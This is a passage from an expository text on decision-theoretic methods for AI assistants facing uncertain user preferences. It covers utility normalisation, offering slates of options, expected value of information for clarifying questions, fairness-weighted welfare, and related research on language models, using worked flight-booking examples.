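All of these rules compare points under P with points under D, but we can't tell from a user's choices how large a point is. If we multiply all of D's utilities by 3, a duration-minded user who always takes the best option will make the same choices as before, even between gambles, but the assistant's decisions can still change.

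| Flight | Utility under P | Utility under D, times 3 | Expected utility at p = 0.8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 9.2 | 24 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 7.6 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 21 | 9.8 | 9 |

With the original numbers, A had the highest expected utility at p = 0.8, with 8.4 against 7 for C. After the change, C has the highest. The minimax regret choice changes from C to B. The maximin choice is still C, but it would be B if we divided D's original utilities by 5.

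Tripling D's utilities has the same effect on expected-utility choices as tripling the odds of D. At p = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of P. Tripling the odds of D makes them 4 to 3, so p = 0.57, and at that probability C also has the highest expected utility in the original table. Even an assistant that knew p exactly could not decide until someone had specified how P's units of utility compare with D's.

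Boutilier (2003) calls this quantity "expected expected utility", because it averages first over the outcomes of an action and then over the possible utility functions. Boutilier warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how those functions are represented, and uses the axioms of decision theory to work out when it leads to sensible decisions. But those axioms describe one person's preferences among gambles. They leave the zero point and unit of each person's utility function open, so they don't determine how many of a price-minded user's points equal one of a duration-minded user's.

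### Normalisation

A designer can choose the units by normalising, which means rescaling every utility function by the same rule before comparing them. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the usual rule, which gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, as in the earlier scale for gambles. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses the same endpoints for utility functions over a range of amounts.

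For the three flights, this rule makes C worth 0.625 under both hypotheses, and multiplying D's column by 3 no longer changes anything. But the result depends on which options are in the set. Suppose the airline adds flight F, which is as expensive as B and includes a two-day wait. It is worth 2 under P and −30 under D, so nobody would book it. But F is now the worst option under D, which raises A's value there to 0.8 and C's to 0.925. At p = 0.5, the average for A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average for C from 0.625 to 0.775, so the assistant switches from C to A.

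A fixed pair of reference outcomes avoids this. The designer could give a free direct flight a utility of 1 and a cancelled trip a utility of 0 under both hypotheses, whatever is on sale. This assumes that the difference between those two outcomes matters equally to every user. Someone travelling to a wedding probably has more at stake than someone with a free weekend, and the designer can't infer how much more from their choices between flights and gambles.

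Normalising weights is another common approach. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a preference as a set of weights on different features, and scales them so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Either scale works for describing a single preference, but the two can give different answers when an assistant averages several preferences.

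Suppose the P column gives each flight's fare score and the D column gives its time score. The assistant thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the user cares only about the fare and a 0.7 probability that the user weighs both scores equally. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced user's weights are 0.5 each, and the assistant prefers A because its expected score is 7.2, compared with 7.0 for C. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the balanced user's weights are about 0.71 each, and the assistant prefers C because its expected score is 9.03, compared with 8.94 for A.

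Assuming that every user has the same β in the Boltzmann formula also fixes the units, but it leads the assistant to mistake careful choosing for stronger preferences. If duration-minded users have a gap of 8 points between A and B but choose with β = 0.75, an assistant that assumes β = 0.25 will infer a gap of 24 points, which has the same effect as tripling their column.

The choices alone don't determine a normalisation, but a designer can at least check whether the decision depends on which one is used. At p = 0.95, the exact units matter little, because A has the highest expected utility even after we triple D's column. At p = 0.8, the booking depends on the units.

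### When a compromise pleases nobody

Flight C works as a compromise because both kinds of user like it almost as much as their favourite. If it were worth only 4 to each, the better of A and B would have an expected utility of at least 6 at every value of p, so an assistant that maximises expected utility would never book C.

Maximin and minimax regret still pick the compromise, because its worst outcome is 4, against 2 for A or B, and its maximum regret is 6, against 8. Yet tossing a coin between A and B would give either kind of user an expected utility of 6 and an expected regret of 4. A designer who uses a worst-case rule should therefore check whether a random choice would do better than the compromise, though a user who loses the toss would get only 2.

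Compromises are often bad when people want one thing or another and have little use for something in between. A traveller who wants either a beach or a mountain resort will not want a hotel halfway between them.

### When a wrong guess is cheap

A compromise is also less useful if the user can easily correct a mistake. In the original table, C is worth 7. If changing a booking reduces the user's outcome by 4 points, through fees and trouble, a duration-minded user booked on A can switch to B and end up with 6 points instead of 2. At p = 0.5, booking A is worth 8 on average, more than C. A user booked on C would keep it, because switching would leave them with only 6.

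This depends on the user noticing in time. If only half of the users who care about duration notice, booking A is worth 7 on average, the same as C. If fewer notice, C is better. Draft itineraries are a good place to guess because the user reads them before paying. With a non-refundable ticket, the user may not notice a mistake until it is too late to change.

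## Offering several options

A single booking has to serve every kind of user at once, but with a slate each user can take the flight that suits them. The value of a slate is therefore the average utility of the option that the user picks from it, which Viappiani and Boutilier call the expected utility of selection. If users always pick the option they like best,

value of slate S = the sum over hypotheses of (probability of the hypothesis) × (utility of the best option in S under that hypothesis)

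Filling a slate with the options that have the highest expected utility, though an obvious method, can leave out the option some users would like best. At p = 0.8, flight A has an expected utility of 8.4, C has 7 and B has 3.6, so the top two are A and C. From that slate, price-minded users will pick A and get 10, and duration-minded users will pick C and get 7, for an average of 9.4. A slate of A and B gives every user 10, although B has the lowest expected utility of the three.

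If A is on the slate, price-minded users won't choose C, and duration-minded users would prefer B. The assistant should therefore judge an option by what it adds to the others. At p = 0.5, C is the best single flight, but a slate of C and either A or B is worth only 8.5.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives a similar example with four laptops. Half the buyers care only about speed and half only about battery life. The two middling laptops have the highest individual expected utilities, 0.55 each, but as a pair their expected utility is only 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the two extreme laptops.

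### Why the best slate is also the best question

The assistant can also use a slate as a question, because the user's pick is evidence about their preferences. The assistant asks which option the user prefers, updates its beliefs and then books whatever now looks best. The slate's value as a question is the average utility of that final booking.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that the best slate of a given size to recommend is also the best choice question of that size, if users choose without error and the assistant asks only once. The two uses don't conflict under these conditions, although one might expect the options most worth having to differ from the ones that reveal most about the user.

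The proof replaces each option on a slate with whichever option is best given that the user picked the original. If the slate is A and C, a user who picks A must be price-minded. The best flight for that user is A, so A stays. A user who picks C over A must be duration-minded, and the best flight for that user is B, so B replaces C.

Offering the new set as a slate is always worth at least as much as asking a question about the old set. For example, suppose the assistant asks "A or C?" and would book B for a user who answers C. If it offers A and B instead, that user can take B, or A if they like it better.

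Any set of options is also worth at least as much when used as a question as when offered as a slate, because the assistant can always book the option the user picked. Replacing the options in the best question of a given size gives a slate worth at least as much as that question, and the best slate of that size is worth at least as much as this new slate. Since the best slate is worth no less when used as a question, it is also a best question of that size.

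The same options can make a good question but a poor slate. Asking "A or C?" is worth 10 because the assistant learns from the reply which kind of user it has, but offering A and C is worth only 9.4 if the user has to take one of them.

The replacement step always produces options that are on sale, so an assistant that asks one choice question gains nothing by asking about made-up flights. The assistant can also let the user decide when to stop, because the flights it would learn the most from are also the best ones to offer.

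### Slates and worst-case regret

A similar result holds for an assistant that has a list of hypotheses but no probabilities. Viappiani and Boutilier define the maximum regret of a slate as

setwise maximum regret of S = the largest value, over all remaining hypotheses, of (utility of the best flight on sale − utility of the best flight in S)

This is 0 for A and B, because each kind of user finds their favourite in that pair. It is 3 for either pair that includes C. When the assistant uses a slate as a question, the slate's score is the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful reply. The slate with the smallest setwise regret is also the best question by this measure. The proof again replaces each option, this time with the minimax regret choice for the users who would have picked it.

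Offering several options can reduce regret far more than offering one good compromise. In one of the paper's examples, with five products and one unknown weight, the best single product has a maximum regret of 0.5. The best pair doesn't include that product and has a maximum regret of 0.07. The best set of four doesn't include it either, and its maximum regret is 0 because it contains every product that could be anyone's favourite.

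### When users make mistakes

People sometimes pick an option they like less. Viappiani and Boutilier first consider a user who picks each of the less preferred options with the same small probability, however bad that option is. The theorem then holds for slates of at most a given size. The size limit is needed because each extra option gives the user another chance to make a mistake, so a shorter slate may be better.

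Under the Boltzmann formula, the best slate may be slightly worse than the best question. The shortfall is at most about 0.28 ÷ β for two options and 0.46 ÷ β for three, or 1.1 and 1.9 points when β = 0.25. If two flights differed by the two-option maximum, the user would still pick the worse one 43% of the time.

| Slate at p = 0.8 | Value without errors | Value with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8.4 | 8.4 |
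| A and C | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| A and B | 10 | 9.0 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 8.4 |

Adding C to A and B does no harm if users never err, but at β = 0.25 it removes most of the benefit of offering a choice. Viappiani and Boutilier saw the same effect with a database of 187 student flats and simulated users who chose noisily. With one method, the slate's value rose as it grew to eight flats, then slowly fell as more were added.

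At p = 0.9, a slate of A and B is still worth 9.0 with β = 0.25, but booking A without asking is worth 9.2. The assistant's guess is then more reliable than the user's pick. The assistant could reach 9.3 by asking "A or B?" and treating the reply as evidence, booking A if the user answers A and C if the user answers B, in case B was a slip. Few users would accept this, so in practice the choice is between booking A without asking and booking whichever option the user picks.

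### Other questions, and more than one

The theorem compares a slate only with other choice questions. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) extends it to every question with the same number of possible replies. No question with two possible replies can improve the final decision more than asking the user to choose between the best pair of available options. "Does a lower fare matter more to you than a shorter trip?" is therefore no better than the best "A or B?" question, provided the user would answer both correctly.

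That proviso can affect which question is best. Suppose users K and H, who feel differently about missing a connection, are equally likely. Under the new timetable, asking which ticket the user wants would be worth 6.5 points if replies were always right, and no question could be worth more. With β = 0.25, it is worth only 5.5, while the earlier question about the free hotel room is worth 6.2 because the user is less likely to answer it wrongly.

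Choice questions can also do worse than other questions when the assistant has several turns. Suppose there are four flights and four equally common kinds of user. Each kind wants a different flight, which is worth 10 to them, and gets nothing from the others. The assistant can ask two questions, each with two possible replies. If each question asks the user to choose between two flights, the assistant will find the right flight for at most three of the four kinds of user, for an average of at most 7.5. If it first asks which pair of flights contains the user's favourite, and then which of the two it is, every user gets 10.

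Cohn and colleagues prove that questions asking which group contains the best option are always sufficient. In the doctoral thesis *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, Cohn (2016) adds that planning n questions with k possible replies each reduces to finding the best slate of kⁿ options. In the example, that slate is all four flights.

### Finding a slate quickly

A program can score a set of flights as a slate by looking only at the flights in the set. Scoring the same set as a question takes more computation, because the program has to search the whole catalogue for the best booking after each possible reply. The theorem allows the program to do the easier calculation and use the result for both purposes.

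Viappiani and Boutilier timed the search methods on a set of 506 houses. Exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best slate. A greedy method, which adds whichever option raises the slate's value most, took 0.93 seconds. Query iteration, which starts with any slate and repeats the replacement step until nothing changes, took 0.05 seconds.

Neither shortcut always finds the best slate. At p = 0.5, the greedy method starts with C and then adds A or B, which gives 8.5, while the best slate gives 10. If users choose without error and no utilities are negative, it always reaches at least 75% of the best value for pairs and 63% for slates of any size. Query iteration can get stuck if it starts from a poor slate, though in the paper's simulations it usually did nearly as well as the greedy method. These times leave out updating beliefs after each reply, which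 occasionally took up to a minute in the later experiments.

The simulations also showed that listing the top options took longer than choosing options as a set. In one test, simulated users looking for a flat picked from three at a time until the program could prove that its recommendation was the best. This took about 35 rounds on average when the program chose the three flats as a set, and about 50 when it showed the three with the lowest individual maximum regret. For the first 35 rounds, the second method made no faster progress than showing random flats.

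### Avoiding the comparison of scales

A slate can also avoid the scale problem that affects every rule for choosing a single flight. If we triple all of D's utilities, duration-minded users still find their favourite in a slate of A and B, so their regret stays at 0. We don't have to decide how many of a price-minded user's points equal one of a duration-minded user's, or even estimate p, because no other slate is better for either type of user.

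This works only if the slate contains a best option for every hypothesis. Suppose a third group of users cares most about a refundable ticket, but the screen has room for only two flights. The assistant must then leave one group without its favourite. The right choice depends on how many users are in each group and how much they would lose, so the units matter again. They also matter when the assistant weighs the benefit of a slate against the effort of reading it.

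### Three ways to write a slate

In a text conversation, the simplest slate is a list of alternatives, such as trip A, which costs €90 and takes eleven hours, and trip B, which costs €240 and takes four. The user doesn't need to know in advance how they would trade money against time. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while choosing. A traveller who has never faced this trade-off can react to specific fares and journey times.

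A conditional answer pairs each option with the preference it suits: "If you want the lowest fare, take A. If you want to arrive sooner, take B." The user can choose quickly by picking the description that fits them, but they may pick the wrong one. Someone who thinks of themselves as thrifty might still be willing to pay €150 to save seven hours, and would realise this only if the answer included the fares and times.

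The assistant can also give one answer and state the assumption behind it: "I've picked A because you usually take the cheapest flight. B is seven hours faster." Most users can accept this without comparing the options. Suppose a full comparison takes each user 1 point of effort, reading the stated assumption takes none, and half of the users who would prefer B notice and say so before the booking. At p = 0.8, the single answer is worth 9.2 and the list 9. At p = 0.5, the single answer is worth 8 and the list is still worth 9. The single answer is better only when p is above 0.75.

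### Language models that answer several readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a language model to list the possible readings of a request, each with its own answer. One request in their tests was to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different database query.

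The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, with reinforcement learning and needed only lists of valid answers as training data. On ambiguous requests, the reward was the share of all valid answers that the model gave. On clear requests, it was the share of the model's answers that were right, so adding answers for other readings lowered the reward.

| Test | Model | All valid answers found (ambiguous requests) | Answers given that were right (clear requests) |
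|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 235-billion-parameter model, prompted to list readings | 50% | 47% |
| | Small model, fine-tuned on example answers | 20% | 71% |
| | Small model, trained with the rewards | 61% | 41% |
| Database queries | 235-billion-parameter model, prompted to list readings | 18% | 58% |
| | Small model, fine-tuned on example answers | 59% | 75% |
| | Small model, trained with the rewards | 74% | 75% |

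On the questions about passages, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to commit to one answer. After training with the rewards, it often listed extra readings of questions that had only one. Saparina and Lapata consider this the lesser mistake when safety is at stake, but the user still has to read the extra answers.

The trained model also found every valid answer to 49% of the questions in a set of database tasks it had not trained on, compared with 9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Human judges checked a sample of its answers to ambiguous requests and found that the stated interpretation matched the answer in at least 90% of cases. However, some failures would mislead a user. The model sometimes described an interpretation correctly but then answered a different question, or wrote only that the question was ambiguous.

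Saparina and Lapata's model also scored higher than a system that asks clarifying questions, 83.0 to 75.1, on a measure of similarity to the right answers. The two systems used different underlying models, and the measure doesn't include the reader's effort, so the result is weak evidence that listing is better than asking. The tests were also about ambiguous wording, and a model that can list two meanings of a sentence may still fail to notice that its user could care about either price or time.

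A model can list only the alternatives it has information about. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book*, the title of more than one film. A model with information about two of the films can give an answer for each, while a model with information about only one has no evidence that the question is ambiguous. Similarly, a travel assistant whose search omits B's airline will offer A and C with no evidence that a better set of options exists.

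### What a slate costs the reader

The best-known evidence that choice can be a burden comes from *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), in which Iyengar and Lepper displayed either 24 jams or 6 on a tasting table in a grocery shop. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

Later experiments often failed to find this effect, which researchers call choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments. The average effect of a larger assortment was close to zero, but results varied widely, and larger assortments did harm in some experiments and helped in others. *Choice Overload: A Conceptual Review and Meta-Analysis* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations and found that overload was more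 likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their own preferences, or they wanted to choose with little effort.

These findings don't establish a maximum number of options. Most of the experiments compared assortments much larger than the two or three options an assistant would normally offer, and a shopper who walks away from a jam display differs from a user who has asked for a flight. The conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified are probably more useful than any fixed number. A user who knows they want the cheapest flight can pick A from a list of ten in seconds, even if the assistant doesn't know what they want, while a user who has never thought about the trade-off may struggle with three.

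Written options also take longer to compare than jars on a table. Saparina and Lapata warn that a long answer covering several readings can overwhelm users, and Herlihy and colleagues list long, hedged replies as one of the ways chatbots respond poorly to underspecified requests. The assistant can save readers effort by stating only how the options differ. If flights A and B use the same airports and allow the same baggage, it can list just the fare and duration of each.

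### Where slates are impractical

Some answers are too long to offer in two full versions. A user who asks for a thirty-page market report won't want to read one version for investors and another for engineers to choose between them. The assistant could instead offer two outlines or two opening paragraphs to show the user the difference. If the choice affects only one chapter, the assistant can write the rest once and offer two versions of that chapter.

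The number of versions also grows quickly when a request leaves several things open. Five independent choices with two possibilities each make 32 combinations. Saparina and Lapata limit their model to five readings, which they found covers most ambiguous cases in existing datasets. They suggest that clarifying questions may be more suitable when a request has more than five.

Offering several options can't replace a decision that the user has to make before the assistant acts. The assistant can describe two flights, but it can't buy two non-refundable tickets and let the user choose later. It has to wait for the user's pick, which causes the same delay as asking a question. If the airline holds seats for a day without charge, the assistant can reserve both and let the user decide that evening. Similarly, a coding assistant can build two versions of a change on separate copies of a program,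 provided that neither affects the working system until the user has chosen.

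## Deciding when a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the reply should improve the final decision by more than the question costs the user. The usual measure of that improvement is the expected value of information (EVOI), which Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define as

EVOI = the sum over possible replies of (probability of the reply) × (expected utility of the best option after that reply) − (expected utility of the best option now)

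Suppose the flight assistant asks whether price or time matters more, and the user always answers correctly. The user then gets a flight worth 10, so EVOI is 10 minus the value of the best booking without asking.

| p | Best booking without asking | Expected utility | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 7 | 3 |
| 0.7 | A | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.875 | A | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | A | 9.92 | 0.08 |

If asking a question subtracts 1 point, it is worth asking when p is between 0.125 and 0.875. If it subtracts 4 points, it is never worth asking, because EVOI is never more than 3. A good compromise, such as flight C, makes questions less valuable. Without flight C, EVOI at p = 0.5 would be 4.

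The penalty for asking and the utilities have to be on the same scale. At p = 0.8, EVOI is 1.6, so the assistant should ask. If it makes the earlier mistake of assuming β = 0.5 instead of 0.25, it will calculate an EVOI of 0.8 and book A without asking.

### When the reply may be wrong

If one reply in ten is wrong, following the reply gets the user an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. At p = 0.5, EVOI falls from 3 to 2.2. A question that lowers the user's result by 1 is now worth asking only when p is between 0.225 and 0.775.

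*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes of preference from false ones planted in an assistant's memory, gives a general rule for decisions with two possible answers. The assistant should ask when its chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the error rate of the replies plus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a mistake. A question loses 1 point and a wrong choice between A and B loses 8, so the ratio is 0.125. Adding the error rate of 0.1 gives 0.225, the same threshold as before. The rule requires both kinds of user to reply wrongly equally often.

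At p = 0.95, this question has no value, because a reply that time matters more would lower p only to 0.68, and the assistant would still book A. But a question that takes no time or effort can't lower expected utility if the assistant's beliefs are right, because the assistant can always make the booking it would have made without asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

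### Information gain

Many systems choose the question that should reduce their uncertainty the most, whether or not this affects the decision. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for two hypotheses is

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is the probability that the user prefers the first of two options, the entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.72 bits at p = 0.8 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the reply.

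Suppose p = 0.8 and the user is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, but the airline assigns seats at random. Asking about seats would gain 1 bit of information, and asking about price and time only 0.72. Yet the expected value of information (EVOI) is 0 for the seat question and 1.6 for the price question. As Vendrov and colleagues point out, often only a small part of the available information affects the recommendation.

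Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. If booking the wrong flight lost the user 80 points instead of 8, the price question would still yield 0.72 bits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of EVOI in which the only reward is for being sure of the user's intent. Information gain works well in a guessing game, where each hypothesis needs a different answer and all mistakes are equally bad. It is also easier to compute than EVOI, which helps explain its popularity.

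### Questions that are worth asking only together

EVOI as defined above assumes that the assistant will act after one reply. Suppose flights A and B are sold out, leaving flight C and a bargain fare. C is worth 7 to everyone. The bargain is worth 13 to a user who has no suitcase and doesn't mind leaving at 5 a.m., and nothing to anyone else. Half of users have no suitcase and half don't mind the early start, independently of each other.

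If the assistant asks only about the suitcase and the user has none, the bargain is worth 6.5 on average, so the assistant still books C, which is worth 7. The question therefore has an EVOI of 0 on its own, and so does the question about the early start. If the assistant asks both, it can book the bargain for the quarter of users whom it suits, and the average rises to 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 7 = 8.5. If each question reduces the value by 0.5, asking both gives a net gain of 0.5. Asking the second only after a favourable reply to the first raises the net gain to 0.75.

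An assistant that plans only one question ahead would book C immediately. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) describes the same failure in programs that choose medical tests. One-step planning can stop too soon, but it doesn't cause needless questions if the beliefs behind it are right, because a question worth asking as the last one is also worth asking when others may follow.

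Full planning treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state, here the user's preference, is hidden. Exact solutions are rarely practical, since even ten questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders.

Heckerman and colleagues propose a less computationally intensive method for cases where no single test is worth running alone. The program ranks the tests by net value, then evaluates the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth running, the program runs the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation. In the flight example, this method would show that the two questions are worth asking as a pair. One-step planning may still be good enough in practice. They cite a 1968 study in which one-step planning did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program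 for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An assistant that volunteers its help can also do nothing. Horvitz studied this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, and could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask whether the user wanted this, or wait.

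The utilities below are invented for illustration.

| LookOut's response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |

The expected utility of each response changes linearly with the probability that the user wants an appointment. Doing nothing is best when that probability is below one third, asking is best between one third and 0.8, and filling in the appointment is best above 0.8. If asking had a utility of only 0.6 whether or not the user wanted an appointment, it would never be the best response.

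The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for a user who is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. Not getting wanted help is worse for a user in a hurry, so LookOut should offer help at a lower probability. Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

LookOut also waited before interrupting, and waited longer for long messages, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on them before turning to their calendars. When it couldn't identify a day for the meeting, it displayed the whole week, a hedge that got the user close to the right day without asking a question.

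### Who loses when the assistant doesn't ask

An assistant that maximises average utility may never ask, even though some of its users would gain a lot from a question. Park, Donahue and Raghavan study this in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), using a model with two groups of users. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether they would pay extra for a central hotel or a guided tour. Users in one group start with "no" for every preference, and users in the other start with "yes". Each preference then flips with a fixed probability below one half, called the noise rate.

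The assistant knows the size of the groups and the noise rate, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest:

utility = n − k − number of wrong guesses

Each question deducts 1 point, as much as a correct guess earns. Asking about a preference therefore gains nothing by itself and is useful only if the reply improves the other guesses.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and n is 10. If the assistant asks nothing, it guesses half the preferences right, for a utility of 5. At a noise rate of 0.1, any two of a user's preferences agree 82% of the time, so one question raises utility to 9 × 0.82, or about 7.4. At a noise rate of 0.4, they agree only 52% of the time. One question then lowers utility to about 4.7, so it is better not to ask.

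With unequal groups, asking nothing can be best even without noise. Suppose nine in ten users belong to the larger group and n is 6. If the assistant assumes that everyone belongs to that group, its members get 6 and the other users get 0, so the average utility is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Asking one question would reveal the user's group with certainty but leave only five preferences to score points on, so everyone would get 5. Not asking therefore gives the higher average, but it gains each user in the larger group only 1 point and loses each user in the smaller group 5.

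### Inequality aversion and hedging

Park and colleagues then use a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to badly served users:

welfare = the average of utility^(1 − γ), divided by (1 − γ)

At γ = 0, this is average utility. As γ grows, low utilities count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off users matter.

Suppose the groups are equal, n is 6, there is no noise and the assistant doesn't ask. If it guesses "yes" six times, half of users get 6 and the rest get 0. If it guesses "yes" three times and "no" three times, everyone gets 3. The average is 3 either way, but at γ = 0.5 the all-"yes" answer has a welfare of 2.4 and the mixed answer has a welfare of 3.5. Inequality aversion therefore favours the mixed answer. Tossing a coin to choose between all "yes" and all "no" doesn't raise welfare, because welfare depends on what each user actually gets and half of users would still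 get 0.

In the model, as the assistant becomes more inequality-averse (as γ increases), the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls to zero. Asking all n questions leaves every user with a utility of 0, because each question lowers utility by as much as a correct guess raises it. If the assistant guesses instead, only users for whom every guess is wrong get 0, and they become rarer as the number of guesses grows.

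The paper also tests the idea on data from 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi. It counts each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. The assistant asks about some kinds and fills in the most likely values for the rest. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking four questions gave the highest average utility but left larger differences between users than asking about all ten. The best number of questions was nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10.

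The model and the data differ at extreme inequality aversion mainly because each question deducts a different number of points in the two. Deducting 0.3 points for each of ten questions leaves every sushi eater with 7 points, while deducting 1 point for each would leave them with none.

The sushi result also depends on how the assistant fills the gaps. The experiment is set up so that everyone likes exactly two of the ten kinds. If the assistant asked nothing and guessed that the user liked none of them, it would be wrong twice for every user, and everyone would get 8, which is better for everyone than asking all ten questions. So the experiment is good evidence that the best number of questions depends on γ, but weaker evidence that a strongly inequality-averse assistant should ask about everything.

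### Questions written by language models

The calculations so far assume a known list of hypotheses and questions, but a language model has to produce both. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) describes one method. The model first writes a set of different solutions that all fit the request, then several possible questions. For each question, it works out what the user would answer if they wanted each of the solutions. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

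A request for a function that searches a list doesn't specify whether the function should return an item's position or whether the item is present. Suppose a model writes twenty candidate programs for this request, of which ten return a position and ten return true or false. Asking which the user wants gains 1 bit of information, while a question that separates two of the programs from the other eighteen gains only 0.47 bits.

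The researchers tested the method on a game of guessing an animal with ten yes-or-no questions. They scored each model by how high the right animal ranked in its final list of guesses, with 10 for first place and 0 if it was missing. They also tested the method on programming tasks, where each question was a test case that a simulated user confirmed or rejected. The models asked four questions per task, and their scores are the share of resulting programs that passed hidden tests.

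| Test | Model | First question the model writes | Question with the highest information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal game | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Simple programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Competition programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 75.3% |

The stronger model gained little on the simple programs but more than the weaker model on the harder ones. The models are old, so the results can't show how much the method would help current ones.

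The method treats all sampled solutions as equally likely. When the researchers weighted the animals by the probabilities GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them, its score fell from 6.2 to 4.1. They attribute this to the model's bias towards certain animals. The method also doesn't determine when to stop asking.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the expected value of information (EVOI) to decide whether a question is worth asking. Their model gives each hypothesis a probability, predicts the replies to each question on a prepared list, and estimates how much each reply would improve its decision. It asks the question with the highest EVOI and acts once no question's EVOI outweighs the burden of asking it.

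They tested the EVOI method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a flight task like Qiu and colleagues', except that the model could also ask questions. They mainly compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The EVOI method needed no tuning, yet it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

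The exceptions came when the penalty for each question was high. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash played a mix of animal-guessing games, worth 1 point, and diagnosis games, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the EVOI method scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the EVOI method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn.

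Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model write its own hypotheses and questions. In their test on household tasks, a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users to learn from, the method satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions.

They also compared EVOI with information gain on ambiguous factual questions. With a small Llama model, the EVOI version reached its best accuracy, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions without passing 0.54. The difference in accuracy is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions. Both versions plan only one step ahead, and the users in all these tests were language models, so the results don't account for people getting tired of answering.

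### Asking first or waiting for a correction

If the user can correct the assistant, the assistant can also learn the user's preference by acting. Suppose the flight assistant shows a draft booking, and the user always notices a wrong flight and corrects it, losing 2 points. At p = 0.7, a draft with flight A needs correcting 30% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6 points. Asking loses 1 point every time, so showing the draft is better, even though a correction loses twice as many points as a question.

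Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include the possibility that users will correct an answer in their calculation. When they let simulated users make corrections, their method asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods they tested with the same model asked more questions when corrections were allowed. Relying on corrections only works if users notice mistakes in time.

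### Assistance games

The rule "ask if EVOI exceeds the cost" can also follow from a more general account of what an assistant is for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now often called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it based on what the human does.

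If the robot learns that the human wants coffee, it aims for the human to have coffee, rather than wanting coffee itself. Because its reward depends on θ, it benefits from learning θ. If it can ask, it can weigh a question's expected benefit against its drawbacks, as it would for any other action, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule for asking.

The human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

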